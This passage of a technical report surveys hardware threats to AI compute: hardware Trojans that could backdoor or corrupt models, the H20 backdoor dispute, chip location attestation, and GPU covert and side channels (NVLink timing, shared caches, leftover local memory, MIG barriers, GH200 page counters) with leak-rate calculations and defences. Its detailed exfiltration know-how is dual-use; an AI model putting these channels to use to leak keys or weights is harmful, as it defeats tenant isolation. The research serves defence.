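The manufacturer has to raise m for this to work, but it may delay doing so for two reasons. After that, an operator who finds that version 18 crashes under load can't return to version 17. Raising m also uses up a limited supply of fuses, so manufacturers tend to save them for serious flaws. Until m goes up, the patched server is still open to a rollback. New servers almost always arrive with old firmware, according to Eclypsium, so an operator has to check the version on delivery as well as the signature.

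### Circuits that wait for a signal

Secure boot relies on the chip to carry out its checks as designed. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the chip's circuit, made during design or manufacture, that no software update can remove. A rare condition, called the trigger, activates the Trojan, and the payload is what the Trojan then does. Smith and Ingram write that a Trojan in a GPU or another AI chip could corrupt a model, insert a back door into it or extract information.

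Manufacturers test chips by feeding in data and comparing the results with the correct ones. A chip with a Trojan gives correct results until the trigger occurs. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a random test input has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching it. At a billion inputs per second, the tester would need about 585 years to try every possible value. Testing is even less likely to set off a trigger that requires several events in the right order.

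A Trojan's payload may also be hard to notice on an AI chip. Neural networks tolerate small errors in their arithmetic, and operators routinely round weights to fewer bits to save memory. If a Trojan slightly changed a few results, the operator could easily mistake the effect for rounding error or an ordinary bad answer from the model.

Measuring a chip's power use or speed might reveal extra circuitry, but the signal is tiny. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a Trojan of a thousand transistors would be one part in 80 million. A laboratory can also strip a chip layer by layer and photograph it, but this destroys the chip, requires the original design for comparison and is weak evidence about other chips from the same factory. For some uses, a more practical check would be to run the same calculation on chips from two suppliers and compare the results, though this roughly doubles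 the cost.

Hardware Trojans work in the laboratory. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan manufactured a small processor with one inside. A capacitor gained a little charge each time a program caused a certain rare event, and when the capacitor was full, the program received privileges it should not have had. Ordinary test programs did not trigger the Trojan. The processor was a simple general-purpose one, not an AI accelerator.

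There is much less evidence of hardware Trojans in deployed chips. Smith and Ingram write that attackers "exploit" AI chips with hardware Trojans, but they cite an academic survey and name no case of a Trojan in a GPU in use. The lack of a named case is only weak evidence that no such Trojans exist, because most people looking for a well-made one would miss it. Still, an operator deciding where to spend money has a much stronger reason to patch BMCs, which attackers are known to exploit.

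### The dispute over the H20

It is hard to prove that a chip has no hidden functions, and in 2025 this became a diplomatic issue. Nvidia had designed the H20 GPU for China to comply with American export limits. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and hand over documents (Fortune, 2025).

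According to the official account in China Daily (2025), the regulator gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had disclosed that tracking and remote shutdown technologies for Nvidia's chips were mature. heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* traces the lawmakers' call to a bill from May 2025. In its statement, the regulator did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20.

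Neither ground shows that the H20 contained a back door. A bill that would require tracking in future chips suggests, if anything, that its sponsors thought existing chips lacked it, and a technology can be mature without being in a particular product. The regulator still had some reason to ask, because Nvidia controls the signed firmware in its GPUs and a Chinese customer has no practical way to inspect all of it.

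Nvidia told AP that its chips have no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later, the company's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* added that its GPUs should not have them either. The post was also aimed at policymakers in Washington who wanted a way to disable smuggled chips. Nvidia called such controls "permanent flaws" and a gift to hackers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Its technical point is a good one, because anyone who stole the key to a universal off switch could shut down hospitals' and companies' GPUs along with the smuggled ones. But outsiders could not verify either Nvidia's denial or the regulator's suspicion.

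### Checking where a chip is

Supporters of the Chip Security Act, an American bill, argue that export limits fail without some check on where chips end up. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. The export-control agency has too few people to follow every shipment.

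Transformer describes a method based on attestation. A trusted server at a known place sends the GPU a message, the GPU returns an answer signed with its key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a GPU that answers after t milliseconds can be at most about

d = 200 · t / 2 kilometres

away. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 km. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a GPU in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km away, can't answer in under 25 milliseconds. Its owner can slow the answer down but can't speed it up. A slow answer proves little, however, because the network may just be busy. The method also locates the key, so someone who extracted the key from a GPU could leave it in Malaysia and ship the GPU to China.

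This check needs no hidden access to the GPU and reveals nothing about prompts or weights. Researchers have demonstrated it on H100s, which weakens the industry's claim that location checks may not be feasible. However, demonstrating it on a few GPUs is easier than running it worldwide while smugglers try to cheat it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, includes a conflicting account from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply, but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this. It argued in October that smuggling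 was very small compared with the computing capacity China already had.

Nvidia has since moved towards tracking through software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in GPU rental) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool already monitored over 100,000 GPUs. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) states that an open-source program on the server collects readings from the GPUs and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool also supports attestation on the two newest generations of GPU. But Nvidia had not explained how it would verify location. If the tool relies on data from the server, a dishonest operator who controls the server may be able to falsify that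 data. The tool also puts Nvidia's cloud service inside the customer's trust boundary, at least for the data it collects.

The bill may not require anything new in the chip. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, in a version that did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The later text offers site inspections and sworn statements as alternatives to a signal from the chip, according to Infobae. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress had not yet passed. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

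The measure would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. Nvidia's warning about kill switches applies much more strongly to that plan, because whoever controlled the licences could stop the chips.

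## Timing leaks on the links between GPUs

A server can leak data even if every chip in it is genuine and runs properly signed firmware. The links between GPUs slow down when they carry more traffic, so a customer who times their own transfers can learn something about another customer's.

### How a delay carries information

Contention occurs when two programs need the same piece of hardware at the same time and at least one of them has to wait. Suppose a link carries 20 GB per second and a program copies 20 MB over it. The copy takes one millisecond if the link is otherwise idle. If a second program is also copying data and the link divides its capacity evenly, the first copy takes two milliseconds. The first program's owner can tell from the delay that the second program was using the link, without reading any of the second program's data.

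To use the link as a covert channel, the sender keeps it busy for a moment to send a 1 and leaves it idle to send a 0, while the receiver times its own small transfers. The sender might be a malicious software library that runs inside a company's container and can read a secret key but has no network connection. The receiver would be an ordinary program that the attacker runs on another GPU in the same server.

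In a side-channel attack, the attacker records the delays over time and compares them with recordings of known programs. This normally shows which program is running or how big its task is, but not the data itself.

Separate address spaces prevent neither of these, because both programs use only the addresses that their page tables permit. Page tables don't limit how much of a link a program can use or how long another program must wait as a result.

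### The cache of a remote GPU

Each GPU has a level-2 (L2) cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A program on one GPU can also store data in a second GPU's memory and read it over NVLink. Nvidia's documentation did not make clear which of the two GPUs would cache that data, so Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (*Spy in the GPU-box*, 2022) measured access times on an Nvidia DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs. The times fell into four groups, from about 250 clock cycles for data in the local cache to more than 850 for data in the remote GPU's main memory. They concluded that each GPU caches data from its own memory, even when another GPU requests it.

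An attacker on GPU B can therefore store data on GPU A, where it shares the L2 cache with the victim's data. When the victim's program uses the same part of the cache, it displaces the attacker's data, and the attacker's next read over NVLink takes longer (about 950 cycles instead of 630 in the experiment). The attacker needs only an ordinary user account and never runs a program on GPU A, so defences that separate the programs running on GPU A don't apply. Tsai and colleagues had exploited the memory on an RDMA card in much the same way.

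The best covert channel reportedly ran at 3.95 MB/s with 1.3% of the bits wrong, using four parts of the cache in parallel. That rate looks too high given the access times. One read over NVLink took at least 630 cycles, or about 0.4 microseconds at the P100's top speed of roughly 1.5 GHz. If each of the four parts carries one bit per read, the channel can move at most about 9 Mbit/s, or a little over 1 MB/s. The unit may be a misprint for megabits, which would make the channel eight times slower but still much faster than the NVLink channels that researchers reported later.

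Dutta and colleagues also tried two side channels. In the first, they recorded which parts of the remote cache the victim disturbed over time and trained an image classifier on the recordings. It identified which of six sample programs was running with 99.91% accuracy on 7,200 test recordings, compared with about 17% for guessing. The programs did very different jobs, such as multiplying matrices and pricing options. The classifier had also seen examples of all six, and the machine was quiet. Accuracy would probably be lower on a busy server with unfamiliar programs.

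The second victim was a small neural network learning to recognise handwritten digits. The researchers varied the number of neurons in its one hidden layer and counted how often the attacker's data had left the cache. The average was 5,653 times with 64 neurons and 10,197 with 512. The four sizes they tried gave clearly different counts, but an eightfold increase in size less than doubled the count, so two similar sizes would be hard to tell apart. The recording also showed that the network had gone through its training data twice. The attack did not recover any weights or training data.

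### Congestion on NVLink itself

Timing differences on the link can leak information without involving the cache. In *Beyond the Bridge*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024) connected two V100 GPUs with NvLink and had one program time small copies between them. A copy took 28,356 clock cycles when a second program, the sender, was idle and 68,368 when the sender was using the link. Neither program had special privileges, but both needed permission to copy data between the two GPUs. This method should work even if the operator partitions each GPU's cache, because the copies would still share the link.

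The preprint reports 45.5 kbit/s with a 3.22% error rate, while the conference version by Zhang and colleagues reports 33 kbit/s. The researchers also recorded delays on the link while running four simulations from OpenMM, a toolkit for modelling molecules, and the four delay curves looked clearly different. They had not yet trained a classifier at the time of the preprint, so it gives no accuracy figure. Four simulations are also too few to show how well the method would work on a server running many kinds of job.

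In March 2025, researchers published NVBleed, an attack whose timing channel reached 70.59 kbit/s on P100 and V100 GPUs, with 4.78% of bits wrong. They also found a leak that required no timing. Nvidia's GPUs count the traffic on each NVLink connection to help programmers find bottlenecks, and ordinary users could read these performance counters, so an attacker could look up how much data had crossed the link.

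With these leaks, the researchers distinguished 18 scientific and machine-learning programs. They also identified which 3D character a victim was drawing in Blender, a graphics program that can use several GPUs. Dutta and Zhang had not tested their attacks across virtual machines, but the NVBleed researchers tested theirs this way on Google Cloud. The attack on Blender still worked, because giving each virtual machine its own GPUs did not hide the traffic between the GPUs.

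### How much a noisy channel can carry

At NVBleed's error rate of 4.78%, a 256-bit encryption key would arrive with about 12 wrong bits and be useless, so the sender has to add redundancy. One simple method is to send every bit three times and let the receiver take the majority. This cuts the error rate to about 0.7%, which still leaves one or two wrong bits per key, and reduces the speed to a third.

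Better codes waste less. The best rate that any code can achieve is the channel's capacity. For a channel that carries zeros and ones and corrupts both equally often, it is

C = R(1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

C is the capacity in correct bits per second, R is the number of raw bits sent per second, and p is the probability that a bit arrives wrong. H(p) is the fraction of the raw rate lost to errors. It is 0 when no bits are wrong and 1 when half of them are wrong, because the receiver can then do no better than guess.

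For NVBleed, R is 70.59 kbit/s and p is 0.0478. The first term of H(p) is 0.0478 × 4.387 = 0.210 and the second is 0.9522 × 0.0707 = 0.067, which add up to 0.277. The capacity is therefore

C = 70.59 × (1 − 0.277) ≈ 51 kbit/s.

At that rate, a 256-bit key takes 256 / 51,000 seconds, or about 5 milliseconds. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits and takes about 157,000 seconds, or 44 hours. The same calculation for the other channels gives:

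| Channel | Raw rate | Error rate | Capacity | 256-bit key | 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote cache, P100 (Dutta and colleagues), rate as printed | 3.95 MB/s | 1.3% | 28 Mbit/s | 9 microseconds | 5 minutes |
| The same, if the unit should be megabits | 3.95 Mbit/s | 1.3% | 3.6 Mbit/s | 72 microseconds | 38 minutes |
| NVLink, V100 (Zhang and colleagues, preprint) | 45.5 kbit/s | 3.22% | 36 kbit/s | 7 milliseconds | 61 hours |
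| NVLink, P100 and V100 (NVBleed) | 70.59 kbit/s | 4.78% | 51 kbit/s | 5 milliseconds | 44 hours |

These are upper limits because the formula assumes that errors occur independently and that the receiver knows where each bit starts, and because codes that come close to capacity work on blocks much longer than 256 bits. A real attacker would need somewhat more time, plus some to set up the channel.

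The difference between the last two columns matters for deciding what to protect. Leaking the 16 GB of weights in Llama-3.1-8B over NVBleed's channel would take about 29 days, and an operator might well notice the odd traffic in that time. Leaking a key would take only 5 milliseconds, which anyone is unlikely to notice. The attacker could then use the key to decrypt any data it protects that they have already copied elsewhere, so a slow channel can still lead to a large loss.

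The formula applies only to covert channels, where the sender chooses what to send. In a side channel, the attacker can use only what the victim's activity reveals.

### Tests on newer GPUs

All three studies used GPUs that Nvidia launched in 2016 and 2017. Published tests on its newer Hopper and Blackwell generations have mostly examined other shared parts. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) sent about 8,500 bits per second between two partitions of one Hopper GPU, using the counters that control the movement of memory pages rather than congestion on NVLink.

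There is little reason to expect faster hardware to leak less. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) reports a covert channel inside a single GPU that reached 20 Mbit/s on the V100, 27 on the A100 and 44 on the H100. The newer GPUs have more computing units that can send in parallel, and each unit needs less time per bit.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant test on Blackwell, which used GPUs with no NVLink between them. The attacker had one GPU and the victim had another. Both GPUs could read and write the server's main memory through its memory controllers, the circuits that operate the memory chips. The attacker had no special privileges and only timed reads of its own buffer. When the victim's GPU wrote to main memory through the same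 controller as the attacker's, those reads took 336 nanoseconds longer than the normal 845. When the victim used a different controller, they took 0.3 nanoseconds longer.

The size of the delay depended mainly on how many different pages the victim wrote to. In tests on an older pair of GPUs, writes at 4 GB/s to a large area of memory caused a delay of about 80 nanoseconds, while writes at the same rate to a small area had little effect. The likely cause is the IOMMU, which has to look up each new page in tables stored in main memory. These lookups compete with the attacker's reads. The signal disappeared when the researchers turned off the IOMMU and returned when they turned it back on. They could do this only on the older machine, so the cause on Blackwell is less certain. Leaving the IOMMU off would be a bad fix because it would let a GPU reach other tenants' memory directly.

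As a covert channel, this is extremely slow. At 20 bit/s the error rate was between 0 and 2%, and a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds to send. Doubling the speed from 50 to 100 bit/s raised the error rate from 0.5% to about 9%, so by the capacity formula the useful rate rose only from 48 to 56 bit/s. Sending a gigabyte at 56 bit/s would take more than four years.

The side channel is more worrying for AI services. Song and colleagues ran language models that kept part of their weights in main memory, a common way to fit a large model on a small GPU. Longer replies kept the memory busy for longer, so an attacker could estimate a reply's length from how long the memory stayed busy. When the researchers set the reply lengths themselves and the attacker could tell where each request began and ended, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.95 or higher with the true lengths, where 1 would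 mean that every reply was in the right order. When the models could also stop on their own, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80. In three of nine runs on the larger models, the attacker couldn't separate the requests.

A very short reply may mean that the model refused to answer, which reveals something about the question. The attacker detected a 0.5-billion-parameter model's refusals with 95.5% accuracy, averaged over refused and answered prompts. On a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 65% in one run and 82% in another, and a third run failed. The method didn't work on Mistral-7B, which refused only 2 of 22 forbidden prompts and answered the others at full length.

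This attack worked only under narrow conditions. Requests had to be about two seconds apart, while a busy service handles many at once. The server's memory also had to be under load, which the attacker can create but someone might notice. When the researchers attacked an unmodified vLLM server that moved KV caches to main memory, their detector did no better than guessing, even with 48 requests running together. The server wrote to memory in short bursts, which may not have kept the controller busy for long enough. Large chat services that run this way are probably safe from this leak. A company that rents one GPU on a shared server and keeps some of its model's weights in main memory has more reason for concern.

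### Keeping tenants apart

The easiest defence is for operators to let only administrators read the performance counters, though customers then lose some of the data they use to tune their programs. This stops the simpler of the two NVBleed leaks but not attacks that measure timing. On the machines that Song and colleagues tested, only administrators could read the hardware counters, and their attack worked without them.

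Operators could also make the GPU's clock less precise, so that small delays are harder to measure. But an attacker can time a hundred transfers together instead of one, or build a rough clock from a program that counts at a steady pace. A less precise clock therefore mostly slows the channel rather than closing it. It also hinders programmers who need accurate timings for legitimate reasons.

A more thorough defence is to give each group of GPUs connected by NVLink to a single tenant. Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, which would already rule out these attacks, but the NVBleed results on Google Cloud suggest that at least one provider's set-up was less strict. This defence can leave GPUs idle, because if a customer needs only three GPUs in an eight-GPU server, the provider can't rent the other five to anyone else. Operators of Nvidia's newer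 B300 servers can reduce this waste by dividing the NVLink switches among several isolated tenants. Someone would still have to test whether traffic in one group changes the timing in another.

Tenants with separate links may still share a memory controller. Song and colleagues recommend placing them on different controllers, which nearly eliminated the signal the researchers measured. This placement limits how many tenants can share a server, and a program may run more slowly if its memory is attached to the other processor. The researchers did not measure either effect.

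Adding noise, for instance with random dummy traffic, makes each bit less reliable, but protecting a key takes an overwhelming amount. If an operator added enough noise to raise the error rate of NVBleed's channel from 4.78% to 25%, the capacity would fall to 13 kbit/s, and a key would still leak in 19 milliseconds. At a 45% error rate, where the receiver does little better than guessing, a key would take half a second and a gigabyte about six months. Protecting model weights therefore takes much less noise than protecting keys. The dummy traffic also reduces the bandwidth available to everyone on the link.

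To defend against a side channel, the victim can instead make different tasks look alike. Song and colleagues had the victim's program touch extra memory so that small and large jobs used the same amount. With 64 MiB of padding (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte), an attacker who had retrained on the padded traffic could still tell the jobs apart 70% of the time. With 256 MiB, the attacker could only guess. The program has to keep touching the extra memory even when it has little to do, and the researchers have not measured how much this would slow a real service. Padding also hides only the amount of memory used, so an attacker might still learn something from the rate of the transfers.

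If each tenant has fixed, reserved time slots on the link, one tenant's traffic can't delay another's, which removes the cause of the leak. Lampson proposed essentially this in 1973, and as he expected, unused slots are wasted. With two tenants, each gets half of the link even when the other is idle. The 270 MB exchange in the Llama-3.1-8B example would take at least 0.6 milliseconds over a 900 GB/s link instead of 0.3. Engines usually make two such exchanges per layer, so reading a long prompt with this 32-layer model would take about 19 milliseconds longer. That delay is small for one user, but the operator would lose half the capacity of an expensive link whenever one tenant is idle.

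Dutta and colleagues suggest monitoring NVLink traffic and partitioning shared hardware only when the pattern looks suspicious, which avoids constant overhead. This might catch a fast covert channel, whose many small transfers differ from the large blocks that normal programs exchange. It is less promising against an attacker who only observes a victim. In one of Song's tests, the victim's model produced 3.06 tokens per second whether or not the attacker was measuring it.

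## Leaks between users who share one GPU

Giving tenants separate links doesn't protect them if they share a GPU. Operators let tenants share because a large GPU is expensive and a small model uses only a fraction of it. Tenants can take turns on the whole GPU, or each can keep a fixed part of it. Researchers have found leaks in both arrangements.

### Memory that nobody cleared

An application uses a GPU by launching many short routines, each doing one job such as multiplying two matrices. (Programmers call these routines kernels, but they are unrelated to an operating system's kernel.) When users take turns, the GPU usually finishes one routine before it starts the next, which may belong to another user.

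Each compute unit in a GPU has a small, fast local memory, typically 16 to 64 KB, where a routine keeps numbers that it needs repeatedly. The next routine on that compute unit uses the same local memory. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that some GPUs did not clear this memory between routines, so one user's routine could read data left behind by another's. The flaw became public in January 2024 as CVE-2023-4969.

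*LeftoverLocals* (2024), a longer account from Trail of Bits, the security company where the flaw's discoverers worked, describes the test. One program repeatedly filled local memory with a known value. A second program read local memory it had never written to and looked for that value. The researchers tried this on 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google then found it on some GPUs from Imagination, a British designer of mobile chips. Nvidia and Arm said their devices were not affected, and the tests found no leak on Intel's. Academics had reported similar leaks on Nvidia GPUs years earlier, which may be why Nvidia had already dealt with the problem.

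The amount of data leaked depends on the size of the GPU. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB of memory each, so an attacker could recover about 5.5 MB after each routine. The researchers ran a language model with seven billion parameters on this GPU, using the open-source program llama.cpp. Over the model's 33 or so layers, the leak added up to about 181 MB per query.

Researchers used this data, left behind in the GPU's local memory, to reconstruct the model's replies. The data from all the layers included around 80 MB of weights, enough to identify a publicly available model. An attacker could then download the complete weights and concentrate on the last layer, which scores the possible next tokens by multiplying a large matrix of weights by a short vector. The matrix took up about 128 MB, far too much for local memory, but the vector was only about 4 KB and leaked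 whole. The attacker could repeat the multiplication with the leaked vector and the downloaded weights to find the token. Doing this for every token produced a readable copy of the reply, with a few words missing, repeated or replaced by similar ones.

The researchers made the attack easier by changing the victim's software. The original llama.cpp kept partial results of the last multiplication in local memory, while their replacement code stored the entire vector there. They argue that their version follows normal GPU practice and that a more complex attack would work on the original, but they did not demonstrate one. A model with secret weights would also be harder to attack, because the attacker couldn't download the matrix.

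The attacker has to run programs on the victim's GPU while the victim is using it. The attack worked between containers on shared Linux servers. Trail of Bits thought large cloud providers were probably safe, since they tend to rent out whole GPUs or physically separate parts of them. On phones, the attacker's app had to run beside the victim's app or come to the foreground soon after it.

### Repairs for leftover data

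The GPU or its driver should clear local memory before another user's routine starts. This need not take long. A compute unit that can write 128 bytes per clock cycle clears 64 KB in 512 cycles, or about a fifth of a microsecond at 2.5 GHz, and all the units can do this at the same time.

One open-source driver for AMD GPUs already cleared local memory, but with a separate routine, so an attacker's routine could run between the victim's and the clearing one. To prevent this, the GPU must treat the computation and the clearing as a single step.

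Users can make their own GPU code clear its memory by overwriting it with zeros, but Trail of Bits warns that this is difficult. The code is often deep inside other companies' libraries. A compiler may also delete the instructions that write the zeros, because nothing later in the routine reads them. A victim would probably not notice an attack, since GPUs don't log reads of leftover memory.

Imagination released a fix in December 2023. By the time of disclosure, Qualcomm had patched some devices and Apple had confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 chip was still leaking that month. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops different processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them.

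AMD's mode appears to be the one described in *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, its bulletin on a related flaw. That mode is off by default, and an administrator has to turn it on. AMD expects the mode to slow work down, and the slowdown to grow with the number of processes that would otherwise have run together. It began releasing the necessary drivers in May 2024, and an update for one data-centre GPU, the MI210, dates from June 2025. An AMD server with current software may therefore still leak if nobody has turned the mode on.

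### What MIG divides

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which Nvidia introduced with the A100 in 2020, splits one GPU into up to seven partitions that work in parallel. Each partition has its own compute units, slices of the L2 cache, memory controllers, GPU memory and internal paths between them. An older Nvidia feature called MPS only limits how much of the GPU each program may use and leaves the caches and memory bandwidth shared.

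With the H100 in 2022, Nvidia extended MIG to support confidential computing, so a trusted execution environment could use one partition instead of a whole GPU. Nvidia's white paper lists cache side channels as mitigated in this design. Separate cache slices prevent attacks like Dutta's, which need the attacker and the victim to share a cache.

MIG doesn't divide everything. All the partitions use the same PCIe link to the server, and tenants who run in containers also use the same GPU driver. On the A100's generation of GPUs, the partitions also shared a cache of address translations, though Nvidia says it closed that leak on the next generation, Hopper.

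In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues used the PCIe link to send data between partitions of an A100. They copied data from the server to up to seven partitions at once, and the time per copy grew roughly in proportion to the number of partitions in use. The fastest covert channel they built on this slowdown ran at 6.8 kbit/s with 3.3% of bits wrong. The method is less useful for spying on a language model that fits entirely in GPU memory, because little data crosses the PCIe link while the model generates a reply.

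### Memory barriers that reach every partition

A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before its later ones begin. For example, one part of a program may write a result and then set a flag to mark it as ready. If the GPU reorders the two writes to save time, another part of the program could see the flag and read an old result. A barrier between the writes prevents this.

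Gu, Levine and colleagues found in *Behind Bars* (USENIX Security 2026) that memory barriers have effects outside their own partition. In one partition of an H100, they ran a routine that only counted, and recorded about 2,000 requests to the L2 cache. When a program in a second partition kept launching routines, Nvidia's profiling tool reported about 43,000 requests for the first partition. Nearly all of the extra requests were memory barriers.

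The likely explanation is that the GPU applies a barrier to every slice of the L2 cache, including slices that belong to other partitions. Loads that arrive while a slice is handling the barrier have to wait briefly. The researchers had to infer from their measurements that the barrier reaches every slice, because Nvidia publishes little about how its GPUs carry out barriers.

An attacker can measure the delay without the profiling tool, which administrators often disable. When the other partition was issuing barriers, a load took about 11 clock cycles longer, an increase of about 0.7% over the usual 1,570 or so. For ordinary loads, this difference was lost in normal variation, but one special type of load had timing steady enough to show clearly whether the other partition was issuing barriers.

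Programmers rarely write barriers into AI code, but on Hopper GPUs the system issues them whenever a program launches a routine. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launched about 19,000 routines to process one prompt. The attacker can observe the pattern of these launches but not the numbers inside the routines.

Gu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 20 language models from three-second recordings of the delays. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 94.3%. They varied the prompts, so the classifier could not rely on one memorised reply per model. As in Dutta's test, though, the training data included recordings of every model it had to identify.

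The attacker could also estimate the length of a reply. A model launches long routines at wide intervals while it reads the prompt, then short ones in quick succession while it writes the reply, and each token it writes adds about the same amount of time. With GPT-Neo 1.3B, the attacker found the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time for replies of 30 to 100 tokens. Prompt lengths were harder to estimate, especially with Llama-3.2 1B, where it was very hard because the model reads prompts too quickly. The two lengths can hint at what the user wanted, such as a summary if the prompt is long and the reply is short.

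These figures apply to a model that answers one request at a time. If a server handles several together, an attacker can see when replies end but can't reliably match each one to a prompt. Gu and colleagues argue that people who rent part of a GPU often process one request at a time, which is plausible for a personal assistant but less so for a company's chat service. Other tenants also add noise. The covert channel's capacity peaked at 1.57 kbit/s on an otherwise idle GPU and fell to between 0.77 and 1.30 kbit/s when one or two other programs were launching routines. The researchers did not report how much this noise reduced the accuracy of the length estimates.

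The attack gave similar results on Nvidia's H200. On the older A100 and A30, the covert channel worked but the attacks on language models did not, because launching a routine did not issue barriers to other partitions. The leak is therefore worse on the H100 than on the A100, although Nvidia designed the newer version of MIG for confidential computing. Gu and colleagues could not test MIG and confidential computing together because Nvidia had not yet released the driver.

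### How the GH200 moves memory

PAGE404, an attack that Nazaraliyev and colleagues described in October 2026, targets Nvidia's GH200, a module that combines a 72-core Arm processor with a Hopper GPU. The attack uses hardware unrelated to the GPU's own cache.

The attack depends on unified virtual memory, which lets the processor and the GPU use the same address for the same data, wherever the data is at the moment. In older systems, a GPU routine that needed data from the server's main memory often had to wait while the driver copied it over. The GH200's GPU can read main memory directly, through a fast link called NVLink-C2C. This is slower than reading its own memory, so the system moves data that the GPU uses often. A KV cache too big for the GPU is a typical case:

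1. The GPU reads data in main memory, and a hardware counter for that region goes up by one.
2. When the counter reaches a threshold, 256 by default, the GPU interrupts the processor.
3. The driver finds out which program the data belongs to and where it should go, then orders the copy.
4. The GPU finds the data in its own memory from then on, and reads it faster.

The driver moves a 64 KB page at a time, but each counter covers 2 MB. The researchers' measurements indicate that the GPU has only 256 counters, which together cover 512 MB of main memory. When all of them are in use, the GPU counts for a new region by reusing one, which erases the earlier count.

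MIG does not divide these counters between partitions. In one test, a program in one partition read a page until its counter was just below the threshold. A program in another partition then read several hundred other pages. When the first program made the last few reads needed to reach the threshold, its page often stayed where it was, because the second program had taken over the counter. The results were about the same with and without MIG.

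### The leak through the counters

A sender and a receiver in different partitions can use this as a covert channel. The receiver reads one of its own pages almost up to the threshold and pauses. The sender then sends a 1 by reading enough of its own memory to take over the counter, or a 0 by doing nothing. The receiver makes its remaining reads, then times the next read to tell whether the page has moved. The channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5%. Using two groups of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

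The two programs must first agree on which counters to use, but neither can see the physical addresses that determine this. The researchers modified Nvidia's driver to study the counters, but designed the attack to work without that change. One of their methods for agreeing on counters fails if another program allocates a large block of memory at the wrong moment, so setting up the channel may be harder on a busy server.

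In the side-channel version, the attacker watches for moments when the victim's activity takes over a counter. The attack identified which of ten small computing programs was running with 94% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. However, the researchers had altered all ten to keep their data in main memory. Programs that keep everything in GPU memory would not use the counters, so this result is weak evidence about a language model that fits on its GPU. A model that overflows into main memory is more exposed.

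The counters may eventually leak more information. A 2 MB region can contain pages from two tenants, and both tenants' reads raise the same counter. The researchers say an attacker could use this to work out how often a victim had read its own page, to within 5%, but they did not use the method against a real application.

### The leak through the driver's delay

The second leak is in the driver that moves the pages. On the GH200, tenants in different partitions share this driver, which handles the steps of a move one after another. If it is busy starting another tenant's program or managing that tenant's memory, the attacker's page has to wait. The attacker measures the wait by counting how many times it can read the page from main memory before the page moves. On an otherwise idle machine, the count is normally 20 to 30.

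As a covert channel, this method reached about 8,100 bits per second with 4% of bits wrong, but only around half of the attempts succeeded. As a side channel, it works against more kinds of victims than the counters do, because the victim doesn't need to keep any data in main memory. The researchers recorded the delays while 25 sample GPU applications ran, and a classifier identified the right application about 94% of the time. Accuracy was also about 94% for 20 language models.

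They then tested the language-model classifier on a GH200 with an older driver at Lambda, a commercial provider. Trained on recordings from CloudLab, a research cloud, the classifier identified the models with 72% accuracy, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. This suggests that an attacker can prepare on one machine and attack another. This version relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, so an attacker who arrived after the service had started would have missed it.

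The driver's delay revealed with 89% accuracy which of 25 processor benchmarks a victim was running, even when the victim didn't use the GPU. The researchers attribute this to a lock that the driver needs before it can read a program's memory map. Their explanation is incomplete, because each program has its own lock, and the victim and the attacker were separate programs. The measurements may still be right, but competition for something else, perhaps processor time, would have to cause at least part of the delay.

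The researchers ran Google's Gemma 3 1B on 20 prompts, one at a time, and estimated the combined length of each prompt and its reply from how long the run took. The mean error was 4.6 tokens.

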